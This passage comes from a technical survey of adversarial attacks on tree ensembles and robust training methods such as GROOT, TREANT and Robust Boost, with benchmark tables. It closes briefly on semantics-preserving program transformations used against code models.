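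A leaf can depend on several features, so changing one leaf may change several features at once. This helps the search get past points where no single-feature change would work. On MNIST, a version that changed one feature at a time ended at an average distance of 0.229, while the leaf-tuple search reached 0.108. Trying all leaves, including those that force changes in other trees, reached 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per image instead of 0.105 seconds.

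The next table compares the full attack, which uses 20 random starting points, with the exact attack and with Cube, a random search designed for trees. The distance is the largest change to any feature, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. A smaller distance means a better attack.

| Data | Exact attack | Leaf-tuple search | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 in 0.013 s | 0.235 in 0.001 s | 0.530 in 0.230 s |
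| MNIST | 0.014 in 375 s | 0.029 in 0.237 s | 0.056 in 4.42 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 in 15 min | 0.028 in 0.370 s | 0.038 in 5.45 s |
| Forest cover types | 0.028 in 10 min | 0.032 in 0.038 s | 0.036 in 0.958 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 in 52 min | 0.004 in 0.036 s | 0.005 in 0.862 s |

On HIGGS, the leaf-tuple search was about 87,000 times faster than the exact attack and found adversarial examples that were almost as close. On the two image datasets, its examples were about twice as far from the original images as the closest ones. Suppose an image has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.014, but the search finds only one at 0.029. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.02, a developer relying on the search would wrongly count the image as robust. However, one pass over the MNIST training images would take about four hours with the search, compared with 260 days with the exact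 attack.

### Smoothing the trees

Replacing each hard threshold in the ensemble with a sigmoid gives a smoothed copy whose gradient an attack can follow. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) changes this method in two ways. The first makes the gradient faster to compute. Every input goes partly down every branch of a smoothed tree, so the exact gradient involves every path. The attack instead samples one path per tree at random, with probabilities given by the sigmoids, which gives the right gradient on average.

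The second change adds random noise to one feature at each step, because the smoothed surface still has nearly flat areas where gradient descent gets stuck. The noise lowered the accuracy of a boosted credit risk model under attack from 42.5% to 36.3%.

They tested the attack on three small datasets, letting each feature move by up to 20, 50 or 80 percentile points. With a limit of 20 points, the accuracy of a random forest that predicts salaries from census data fell from 77.6% to 7.1%. Using all paths took 3.21 seconds, while sampling them took 0.37 seconds and gave almost the same result. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs, took 1,084 seconds and lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

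The smoothed attack did less well on the credit-risk model. It reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 42.3% in a third of a second, but GenAttack reduced it to 25.4% in 90 seconds. A developer who used only the smoothed attack would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at least 16.9 points. Castiglione and colleagues describe their method as more than ten times faster than NES, which estimates gradients from random samples. In their measurements, only the sampled version on the salary data was that much faster. The version using all paths was between one and five times as fast as NES. They did not compare their method with the exact attack or the leaf-tuple search, so its distance from the optimum is unknown.

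The best amount of smoothing differed by a factor of four across the three datasets, so the smoothing needs some tuning for each new model to make the attack as strong as possible.

### Reusing the same features

The attacks described so far start from scratch for every input. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that successful attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for a digit classifier and a web spam detector. For each model, the features that changed in more than 5% of the examples made up less than 10% of all features.

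Their method first attacks 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It keeps the most frequently changed 5% of features and checks on another 100 inputs whether attacks limited to these features miss too many adversarial examples. If they do, it tries 10%, 20% and 30%, and uses 40% if those also miss too many. All other features then stay at their original values, which makes many branches unreachable. The method removes those branches and attacks the smaller ensemble.

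Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also fools the full one, because the input takes the same path in both. However, if the search finds nothing, an adversarial example that changes one of the other features may still exist. Cascioli and colleagues therefore tested two versions. The *pruned* search uses only the smaller ensemble and can miss these examples, while the *mixed* search runs the original attack on the full ensemble whenever the smaller one yields nothing.

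They applied both versions to the exact attack and to Veritas, a fast approximate attack that searches for compatible leaves. Across ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the pruned search was 9 times faster on average (ranging from 1.4 to 36 times) and the mixed search 4 times faster (1.1 to 20.5 times). The pruned search succeeded on about 90% of the inputs for which the full search found an adversarial example. The mixed search fell back on the full ensemble for 10.5% of inputs.

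The pruned and mixed searches often found adversarial examples that were farther from the original input than those found by the exact attack. On boosted digit models, the average distance was 0.006 with the exact attack and 0.021 with the pruned search, which made the models look more than three times as robust as they were. The mixed search gave almost the same distance as the pruned search because it accepts any example found on the smaller ensemble without checking for a closer one.

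Veritas instead searches within a fixed distance for the input on which the model is most confident of the wrong answer, an objective closer to the inner search of adversarial training. On boosted models, pruning reduced this confidence by between 7 and 27 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Training on examples found with pruning would therefore use a weaker attack than the full search.

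Without pruning, Veritas attacked 10,000 digits in 48 seconds, while the leaf-tuple search took 48 minutes on the same boosted model. Pruning reduced Veritas's time to 19 seconds. Cascioli and colleagues suggest using the pruned search to generate training data, but they did not retrain any models on that data. A retrained ensemble might rely on other features, and the developer would then have to repeat the feature selection.

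### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues used symbolic prediction to generate more than 11 million adversarial examples for their boosted model of 2s and 6s. The attack changed up to 28 pixels to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong digit, even after the prediction had flipped. They chose 28 because changing that few of the 784 pixels can't turn a 2 into a 6 for a human reader.

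Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5 to 28.7 seconds per image for the exact attack on a boosted model of the same two digits, depending on the distance. At that speed, generating the same number of examples would take about one to eleven years.

The trees had to grow from depth 4 to depth 6 to reach an acceptable error rate on the altered data. The resulting model was also much harder to test, and the exact solver had not finished after a day on a six-core processor. The researchers instead started it from the fast attack's solution and stopped it after an hour. Their measured distances to the nearest adversarial example are therefore upper bounds for this model, and the gain in robustness to pixel changes could be smaller than it appears. Stopping the solver early can't explain the loss of robustness under the other three distances, because there the attacks found closer adversarial examples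 than they did for the original model.

### Training on all the alterations at once

In *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019) build the worst-case loss directly into boosting. A tree can only place its thresholds between values that occur in the training data, so these values divide each feature into a known set of intervals. One point from each combination of intervals the attacker can reach is enough to cover every possible alteration.

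Boosting needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's predictions, but the maximum over the alterations isn't smooth. They replace it with the LogSumExp function:

$$\log \sum_{z \in A(x)} e^{\ell(z)}$$

Here A(x) is the set of representatives for input x, and ℓ(z) is the loss on z. For losses of 1, 2 and 5, the formula gives 5.07, close to the maximum of 5, and the worst alteration gets 94% of the weight in the gradient. The approximation becomes less accurate for large sets, since the result exceeds the maximum by log n when n alterations have equal losses.

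The method also has to generate every representative, so the attacker's options must be few. In their experiment, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and people with lower incomes alter their records to qualify for a loan. They can, for example, add up to eight working hours per week in steps of four, or up to $2,500 of capital gains in steps of $500. Together, the rules allow at most 432 versions of a record, and letting people alter a few more features would make this number far larger.

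The results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners) and recall (the share of high earners the model finds).

| Training method | F1, no attack | F1, attacked | Precision, attacked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.635 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.631 | 0.626 | 0.822 | 0.505 |
| LogSumExp training | 0.710 | 0.658 | 0.653 | 0.663 |

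Adversarial boosting did no better than ordinary boosting on F1. The attackers were all low earners, so the added examples were too, and the model learned to predict low incomes too often. LogSumExp training avoids this problem because it adds no examples. A lender worried mainly about undeserved loans might still prefer adversarial boosting, since 18% of the model's approvals under attack were wrong, compared with 35% for LogSumExp training. The experiment covers a single dataset, and LogSumExp training improved F1 under attack by only 0.028 over ordinary boosting.

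### Carrying changes through to the features

A fraudster can change the amount or time of a card payment, but the model uses features computed from many payments, such as the number made with the card in the last 24 hours. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore alter the raw transaction and then update its features.

Some updates are simple. If a card's payments in the last hour total $1,200 and the fraudster reduces the current payment from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder because other payments may enter or leave the 24-hour window. Recomputing these features for every candidate would be slow, so the researchers estimate them. For large groups, such as all the payments to a big shop, they look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they train a separate model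 to predict the new value.

Each change has a cost based on interviews with fraud experts, scaled so that making every change to the maximum costs 100. Disguising the location costs 4, while switching to a different stolen card costs 49. The search goes through the raw fields in random order, tries several values for each and keeps any that lower the fraud score. The training loop attacks a sample of fraudulent payments, updates the boosted model on the results and repeats.

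Without attacks, the retrained model performed 4% to 7% worse than the original. Under moderate attacks, the original lost about 30% of its performance, and under very aggressive attacks it was no better than guessing. Retraining prevented these losses. For a system under constant attack, this seems a good trade, although the estimated features may sometimes differ from those of any real payment.

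### Passing robustness from a neural network to trees

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) searches for adversarial examples on a neural network instead. The data includes categories such as email providers and countries, where each change has its own financial cost. An existing discrete search took 1 to 10 seconds to find one adversarial example, so one pass over 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days.

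To use gradients, the method lets an input be a mixture of categories, such as 70% one email provider and 30% another. After each gradient step, a projection makes the shares add up to 1 and keeps the total cost within the attacker's budget. Only the embeddings in the network's first layer are trained on these attacks, while the other layers are trained on unaltered data. The trees then receive the embeddings in place of the original categories and need no adversarial training.

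Passing the embeddings directly to the trees did little to make them more robust. A tree can put a threshold between two vectors however close they are, whereas a network usually gives similar outputs for similar vectors. The researchers therefore added a step that merges embeddings, since a tree can't separate two categories with the same vector. They report that the resulting trees keep their high accuracy and are more robust than those from earlier methods.

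### Random search on security data

Rajhans and Khawarev used a random search called Square Attack against their phishing model. In July 2026, they also reported using it for offline augmentation. They attacked training examples with changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, added enough altered copies to enlarge the training set by 25%, and retrained the models.

They tested the method on phishing addresses and on UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic that includes intrusions. The figures below are accuracies under Square Attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3.

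| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.299 | 0.374 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost improved most on phishing, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. The forest trained on network traffic also improved, but its accuracy at the largest perturbation size was still only 7%. The phishing forest became slightly less robust. Rajhans and Khawarev think the training perturbations were too large for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest choosing the size by cross-validation. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since the same forest before retraining scored 0.793 in their main comparison and 0.769 in this experiment, a difference about half as large as the drop.

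The choice of attack matters for judging such results. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is the slope-estimating attack that made the phishing model look almost perfectly robust. It estimates the gradient for feature j by adding a small amount h to that feature alone:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x + h e_j) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here e<sub>j</sub> is a vector with a 1 for feature j and 0 for every other feature. If the small change crosses no threshold, both losses are the same and the estimate is zero. A slightly larger change might still flip the prediction, whereas a true gradient of zero would mean that the model ignores the feature. When most of the estimates are zero, they provide almost no information about which direction to change the input in.

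XGBoost's average scores on the four datasets in the study were between 0.886 and 0.997 under ZOO, but only between 0.299 and 0.460 under Square Attack. The gap was similar when the researchers repeated the experiments with five random seeds. ZOO worked better on random forests, which average many trees and so have smoother outputs. But it still missed most of their weakness on network traffic, where they scored 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under Square Attack.

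Testing only with ZOO can also lead a developer to conclude wrongly that retraining made a model less robust. For XGBoost on phishing, accuracy under Square Attack doubled after retraining, while accuracy under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the fall to the retrained model being smoother, which makes ZOO's gradient estimates more useful.

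## Building the attacker into the choice of splits

Adversarial boosting leaves the splits of earlier trees in place, so an attacker can still exploit them. Chen and colleagues instead account for the attacker while growing each tree. Their algorithm scores each threshold by how well it separates the classes after the attacker has moved the points near it, and keeps the best one. Finding such a *robust split* requires no adversarial examples, because the algorithm only has to work out which training points are close enough to cross the threshold and which of them the attacker would move.

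### A perfect split that fails under attack

Suppose a node contains three negative and three positive examples, and the algorithm is considering the threshold t = 0.5 on one feature. The negatives have the values 0.30, 0.42 and 0.48, and the positives have 0.53, 0.58 and 0.70. If p is the share of positives on one side of the split, the Gini impurity of that side is

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each. Here both sides are pure, so the score is 0, the best possible.

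If the attacker can change the feature by up to e = 0.1, the points at 0.42, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.58 can end up on either side of the split, while those at 0.30 and 0.70 are too far away to cross. The attacker moves 0.42 and 0.48 to the right and 0.53 to the left, which leaves one negative and one positive on the left and two of each on the right. Both sides are evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5, so the split is no better than not splitting.

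A second feature separates the same six examples less neatly, with three negatives and one positive on the left and two positives on the right. The left side has an impurity of 0.375 and the right side 0, for a weighted average of 4/6 × 0.375 = 0.25. The attacker can't change this average because none of the feature's values lie within 0.1 of the threshold.

| | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack |
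|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training splits on the first feature, and robust training splits on the second. The robust split misclassifies one of the six examples even without an attack, so it lowers clean accuracy.

The attacker can assign m movable points to the two sides in 2<sup>m</sup> ways. That is only 16 in this example, but about 10<sup>15</sup> with 50 movable points. The algorithm also has to repeat the calculation for every candidate threshold of every feature at every node.

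### Counting points instead of trying assignments

Most of the 2<sup>m</sup> assignments give the same Gini impurity as another assignment, because the impurity depends only on how many points of each class are on each side. In the example, the attacker can send zero, one or two of the movable negatives to the left, and likewise for the positives, which leaves nine cases instead of 16. With 1,000 movable points in each class, there are about a million cases instead of 2<sup>2000</sup>.

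Chen and colleagues narrow this down further. A split is useless when the left side receives the same share of the negatives as of the positives, because the side a point falls on then gives no information about its class. The attacker therefore tries to make the two shares as equal as possible. For each possible number of negatives on the left, the algorithm calculates the number of positives that brings the shares closest, so the work grows in proportion to the number of movable points.

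*GROOT*, an algorithm from Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaces this loop with a formula. Let N<sub>0</sub> and N<sub>1</sub> be the numbers of negatives and positives at the node, and L<sub>0</sub> and L<sub>1</sub> the numbers that are on the left and can't be moved. If the attacker sends y movable negatives and x movable positives to the left, the shares are equal when

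$$\frac{L_0 + y}{N_0} = \frac{L_1 + x}{N_1}$$

Vos and Verwer prove that the impurity is concave in x and y, so it has no separate peaks, and that its highest points lie on this line. In the example, one negative and no positives are fixed on the left, so the equation becomes (1 + y)/3 = x/3, or y = x − 1. The attack described above (x = 1, y = 0) lies on the line, as does another equally bad attack (x = 2, y = 1).

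GROOT takes the point on the line closest to the unattacked position, because reaching it requires moving the fewest examples, and rounds it to whole numbers. Before the attack, both movable negatives and neither of the movable positives are on the left, so x = 0 and y = 2. The closest point on the line is x = 1.5, y = 0.5. Rounding both numbers up or both down gives an impurity of 0.5, but rounding one up and the other down gives only 0.444. The impurity can therefore be slightly too low when a node has few examples, but with thousands, rounding should make hardly any difference.

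The formula takes the same time to evaluate however many points are movable. GROOT considers up to three times as many thresholds as ordinary training because it also checks the values at which a point enters or leaves the attacker's reach. Its running time still grows as n log n in the number of examples n, the same rate as for an ordinary tree, and sorting takes most of that time.

Developers can set a different limit for each feature, allow changes in only one direction, or let points from only one class move. The last option suits spam filters, since people who send ordinary email have no reason to make it look like spam. Another setting, ρ, is the fraction of movable points that the attacker moves, for cases where only some malware authors try to evade the detector.

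### Four cases for boosted trees

In gradient boosting, the points are no longer interchangeable. Each has its own gradient, which depends on the error left by the earlier trees, so it matters which points the attacker moves as well as how many. Chen and colleagues note that finding the worst assignment is then NP-hard in general. Their version for XGBoost checks only four cases:

1. The attacker moves nothing.
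2. All movable points go to the right.
3. All movable points go to the left.
4. All movable points switch sides.

The algorithm uses the worst of the four scores. For the first feature of the example, the Gini impurities are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.444. They don't include the true worst case of 0.5, because reaching it requires moving three of the four points. The algorithm would still choose the second feature, which has an impurity of 0.25. But it would score the first feature the same as one with a fixed impurity of 0.444, even though an attacker can make the first feature useless. Each of the four cases is a possible attack, so the algorithm can underestimate the damage but never overestimate it.

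The shortcut still made models much harder to fool in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On the handwritten digits 2 and 6, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the exact attack had to change pixels by an average of 0.064 to fool an ordinary boosted model. With robust splits this rose to 0.315, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Adversarial boosting had made the same kind of model easier to fool by this measure. The robust trees had a depth of 6 instead of 4, but on the ten-digit data, changing the depth of ordinary trees did not make them nearly as robust.

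Clean accuracy fell more on other data. On the HIGGS particle-physics data, it fell from 76.0% to 70.9%, and the average change needed for a heuristic attack to succeed rose only from 0.014 to 0.022. On cod-rna, a set of genetic data, clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

### Keeping later splits from helping the attacker

The algorithm chooses a tree's first split before the lower splits exist, whereas the attacker sees the whole tree before choosing a change. So even if the attacker would move a point across the first threshold in a tree with only that split, leaving the point where it is may do more damage once the tree has grown further.

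Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, describe a training algorithm that prevents this. For a given feature and threshold, TREANT looks for the two leaf predictions that minimise the loss under attack. Write l and r for the predictions on the left and right, y for the correct label and ℓ for the loss on one point. The objective is

$$\min_{l,\,r}\;\sum_{\text{fixed left}} \ell(l,y) + \sum_{\text{fixed right}} \ell(r,y) + \sum_{\text{movable}} \max\{\ell(l,y),\,\ell(r,y)\}$$

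Once l and r are fixed, the worst side for each movable point doesn't depend on where the others go. Evaluating the loss therefore takes m comparisons, one for each movable point, instead of checking all 2<sup>m</sup> assignments. The sum is also convex for the usual loss functions, so a numerical solver can find the best l and r.

In the six-point example, with labels 0 and 1 and squared error as the loss, the best predictions for a split on the first feature are 0.5 on both sides. The loss under attack is then 1.5, the same as without a split. A split on the second feature has a loss of 0.75, so TREANT also chooses the second feature.

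Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with later splits using seven points whose labels are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split puts −2, −1 and 0 on the left, but the attacker can move the point labelled 0 to the right. TREANT predicts −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right. The attacker does best by moving the point, which raises its squared error from 1.5² = 2.25 to 1.6² = 2.56. The total loss is then 3.7.

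Next, the algorithm splits the right leaf on a feature that the attacker can't change. This separates the moved point and one of the points labelled 2 from the other three, and the best predictions for the two groups appear to be 1 and 2. If the moved point stayed there, its loss would be 1. But the attacker can now leave it on the left, where its loss is still 2.25. The total loss rises to 3.75, so the extra split makes the tree worse.

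TREANT avoids this by adding a constraint that the point's loss on the right must remain at least 2.25. The new leaves then predict 1.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 2. The attacker no longer gains by moving the point to the other side, and the total loss falls to 3. Calzavara and colleagues call this property *attack invariance*. It ensures that when TREANT accepts a new split, the loss under attack on the training data falls, apart from small numerical errors. The tree may still not be optimal, because the algorithm is greedy.

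GROOT doesn't have this safeguard. It passes the moved points to the side the attacker would choose, so the lower splits are fitted to attacked data, but those splits can still create better options for the attacker. Omitting the safeguard means GROOT doesn't have to run a solver for every candidate threshold.

### Single trees in practice

Vos and Verwer compared the methods on 14 mostly small datasets, using single trees of depth 4. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1. For a single tree, checking every leaf the attacker can reach gives the exact robust accuracy. This accuracy averaged about 56% across the datasets for ordinary trees, 75% with the four cases, and 77% with both TREANT and GROOT. GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT.

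Results varied widely between datasets. On spambase, a dataset of spam and ordinary email, robust accuracy rose from 34.0% with ordinary training to 87.4% with GROOT and 83.7% with TREANT. On sonar data, TREANT did better, with 50.0% against 43.2% for GROOT and 4.9% for the ordinary tree. Vos and Verwer think attack invariance may explain why TREANT sometimes did better. On two datasets, the ordinary tree was as robust as any other because it could use features whose values were more than 0.1 apart.

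All of these algorithms are greedy, choosing one split at a time, so they could miss a better tree that an algorithm would find by choosing all the splits together. Vos and Verwer, in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), used general-purpose solvers to search for the best possible robust tree. On the datasets they tried, the greedy methods scored close to the optimum.

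### Robust trees in a forest

A forest that decides by majority vote is robust on an input if more than half its trees are correct under every allowed alteration. Training each tree separately doesn't ensure this, even if each is as robust as it can be.

Suppose three trees each test a different feature, and an input lies close to all three thresholds. An attacker who can change every feature at once can fool all three trees with one altered input. The training algorithm doesn't account for the first tree's weakness on that input when it grows the second. But if one tree fails only when a feature increases and another fails only when that feature decreases, no single input fools both, and the forest is more robust than testing each tree separately would indicate. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the whole forest.

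Calzavara and colleagues grow the trees of their forests separately and leave coordination between them to future work. The forests still did well in experiments that gave the attacker a budget for realistic changes, such as reporting more working hours or a lower credit card bill. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for the largest budgets, with models trained against the same attacker.

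| Data | Adversarial boosting | Four cases | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

The four cases did worse here than adversarial boosting, and on two datasets they were barely better than guessing. This seems to conflict with the single-tree results, where they came within about two points of GROOT and TREANT, but the models and attackers were different. The models here were boosted ensembles, and the attackers had a limited budget and rules that often allowed changes in only one direction. Calzavara and colleagues also gave adversarial boosting an advantage by replacing its original heuristic attack with an exhaustive one.

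A forest can have its own guarantee if the attacker can change only a few features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can change any b features by any amount. The method divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each group. With b = 3 there are seven trees, and the attacker can affect at most three of them, so at least four give the same answer as before. Repeating this with new random groups gives a larger forest in which a majority of trees are still unaffected.

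This requires no search during training, but it guarantees only that most trees keep their predictions, not that the predictions are correct. In this example, each tree can also use only a seventh of the features, which can make it less accurate. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker can change every feature slightly, as in the tests of GROOT.

### Boosting with a guarantee

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) builds the attacker into the loss of the whole ensemble. The method, often called Robust Boost, starts from *decision stumps*, trees with a single split. The attacker may change every feature by up to e.

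An ensemble of stumps is much easier to attack than an ensemble of deeper trees. Each stump tests one feature, so the total score is a sum of contributions, one per feature. The attacker can minimise each contribution independently by checking the intervals between that feature's thresholds. Adding up the minima gives the exact worst score. For T stumps, the running time grows as T log T, again because of sorting.

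Suppose two stumps test the same feature, which has the value 0.50, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The correct class is positive. The first stump gives a score of 2 if the value is at least 0.45 and −1 otherwise. The second gives 2 if the value is below 0.55 and −1 otherwise. The attacker can move the value below 0.45 or above 0.55, but not both, so the lowest possible total is −1 + 2 = 1. Since this is still positive, the prediction is robust.

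Deeper trees mix several features, so the contributions no longer separate. Robust Boost then calculates the worst score for each tree on its own, by checking the leaves within reach, and adds these scores together. If f<sub>k</sub> is the score of tree k and y is the correct label, written as 1 or −1, then

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_k y f_k(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_k \min_{\delta}\, y f_k(x+\delta)$$

The right-hand side corresponds to an attacker who can show each tree a different altered input. No real attacker can do this, so the calculation can overestimate the damage but never underestimate it. For the two stumps above, it gives −1 − 1 = −2, which wrongly suggests that the prediction might change.

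For every training example, Robust Boost has the sum of the worst scores of all the earlier trees. It chooses the new tree's splits and leaf values to reduce the resulting bound on the loss, then prunes the tree to make sure that the bound falls for the training set as a whole. Unlike a forest of separately grown trees, the ensemble can therefore focus on inputs where it is still vulnerable. The guarantee covers only the bound on the training data, so a developer still has to measure robustness on new data.

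Andriushchenko and Hein compared boosted trees trained in four ways. For each, they used a solver to calculate the exact robust accuracy on test data, which the table shows in per cent. All features were scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Data | Largest change | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four cases | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
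| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| Speed-limit and roadworks signs | 0.031 | 94.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 95.3 |

Robust Boost had the highest robust accuracy on these and on the three other datasets in the comparison. On the speed-limit and roadworks signs, adversarial training and the four cases produced models less robust than the ordinary one. Adversarial training used only ten steps of the Cube random search, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. Compared with ordinary training, clean accuracy was unchanged on breast cancer, at 99.3%, but fell from 77.3% to 72.7% on diabetes.

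For models trained with the bound, it differed from the exact robust accuracy by at most half a percentage point on all eight datasets. For the ordinary model of the digits 2 and 6, it would have certified none of the images, although 10.4% of them were robust. Training on the bound apparently tends to produce trees for which the bound is accurate.

Robust Boost also put almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while the ordinary and adversarially trained models often had thresholds close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are completely black or white, with values of 0 or 1. Changing one of these pixels by 0.3 can move it across a threshold close to its original value, but not across one between 0.3 and 0.7.

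On photographs, good splits can't make up for the limits of trees that split on individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255, Robust Boost had a robust accuracy of at least 25.3% and a clean accuracy of 41.5%. Adversarially trained neural networks keep about 46% accuracy under strong attacks.

The running time of Robust Boost grows with the square of n, the number of training examples. In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) reduced this to n log n for a single provably robust tree and used such trees in a boosted ensemble. They report that their methods are at least as robust as other provable methods, and faster.

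### Training time and robustness compared

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos compared eight ways of training ensembles on six datasets. The smallest dataset described 178 wines, and they took samples of 10,000 from the large fraud and malware datasets. They repeated each experiment seven times on a single processor core. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and testing.

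They chose the size of the allowed changes so that an attacker could fool an ordinary random forest on about 10% of the inputs it had classified correctly. They then tuned every method, including the ordinary ones, for both clean and robust accuracy, and measured robust accuracy with the exact solver. The table shows median robust accuracy, then median training time in seconds. The times cover only the final training run, not the tuning.

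| Data | Ordinary forest | Forest with four cases | GROOT forest | TREANT forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.86 (0.08) | 0.88 (0.48) | 0.86 (0.40) | 0.77 (539) | 0.83 (11.3) |
| Ionosphere | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.28) | 0.92 (0.53) | 0.88 (2,905) | 0.90 (36.4) |
| German credit | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.71 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.66 (1,443) | 0.72 (15.4) |
| Adult income | 0.84 (0.27) | 0.85 (0.89) | 0.84 (0.63) | timed out | 0.85 (287) |
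| Microsoft malware | 0.41 (0.62) | 0.57 (4.06) | 0.58 (3.20) | timed out | 0.60 (442) |
| CIS Fraud | 0.10 (0.32) | 0.73 (2.20) | 0.76 (2.51) | timed out | 0.78 (2,823) |

On CIS Fraud, GROOT raised robust accuracy from 0.10 to 0.76 and added just over two seconds to the training time. Robust Boost reached 0.78 but took more than 1,100 times as long as GROOT. On the malware data, Robust Boost also beat GROOT by two points but took about 140 times as long to train. On the Ionosphere radar data, TREANT took 48 minutes and was less robust than GROOT, which took half a second.

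The ordinary forest did much worse on CIS Fraud than expected from how the perturbation size was chosen. Its clean accuracy was 0.77, so losing a tenth of its correct predictions would have left about 0.69. Gerlach and colleagues chose the size using a separately tuned forest, and the result may depend strongly on the details of the forest. The allowed change was only 0.00015, so many of the ordinary forest's thresholds must have been extremely close to the data. Moving these thresholds slightly probably reduces accuracy only a little, and GROOT's clean accuracy was also 0.77. On the other datasets, GROOT's clean accuracy was at most three points below the ordinary forest's.

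The four cases worked better in forests than in boosting. On CIS Fraud, the boosted version had a robust accuracy of only 0.41, against 0.73 for the forest. On Ionosphere, its robust accuracy of 0.80 was no better than that of ordinary boosting. Gerlach and colleagues could not explain these poor results. One possible reason is that the boosted version has to estimate the worst case for points with different gradients, where four cases may miss more, but the experiment did not test this.

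Adding random noise to the training data was not a reliable substitute for robust splits. On the German credit data, a forest trained with noise had the highest clean accuracy, 0.78, but the lowest robust accuracy, 0.50.

Robust accuracy can also be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. A model that nearly always predicts the common class is hard to fool but not very useful. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models on CIS Fraud behaved this way.

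On three of the six datasets, ordinary forests with settings tuned for robustness did about as well as GROOT. They matched its robust accuracy on Wine and Adult income and exceeded it by one point on German credit. The best robust method beat them by at most two points on these datasets. Tuning for robustness requires repeatedly testing the forest under attack, but developers who already run such tests can try an ordinary forest first with little extra effort.

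## Searching for program changes that keep behaviour the same

If an attacker can change a number by a limited amount, the possible values form an interval, and the algorithms for robust splits only have to check whether a threshold lies inside it. An attacker changes a program by applying rewriting rules, such as "rename a variable". Each rule can apply in many places and may require choosing a new name. No formula gives the most harmful combination of rules, places and names, so an attack has to search for it.

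### Rules for rewriting programs

A *semantics-preserving transformation* changes a program's text but leaves its behaviour the same. Typical examples are:

- renaming a variable, a parameter or an object's field
- adding dead code that never runs, such as `if (false) { int x = 0; }`
- adding a statement that prints some text
- replacing control flow with an equivalent form, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop.

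In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables appeared in 25 of the publications, adding dead code in 12, converting `for` loops to `while` loops in nine and adding print statements in five.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so researchers change programs using rules that should preserve behaviour wherever they apply. Yefet and colleagues chose renaming variables and adding dead code because neither requires an analysis of what the program does. Swapping two statements does require such an analysis, because it preserves behaviour only if neither statement depends on the other.

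Transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. Hort and colleagues applied 39 such transformations from four publications to C functions, checked up to 20 results of each by hand, and found that 23 of the 39 transformations changed what the code does. If such a change adds a bug to a function labelled as safe, the label becomes wrong, and adversarial training teaches the model the wrong answer.

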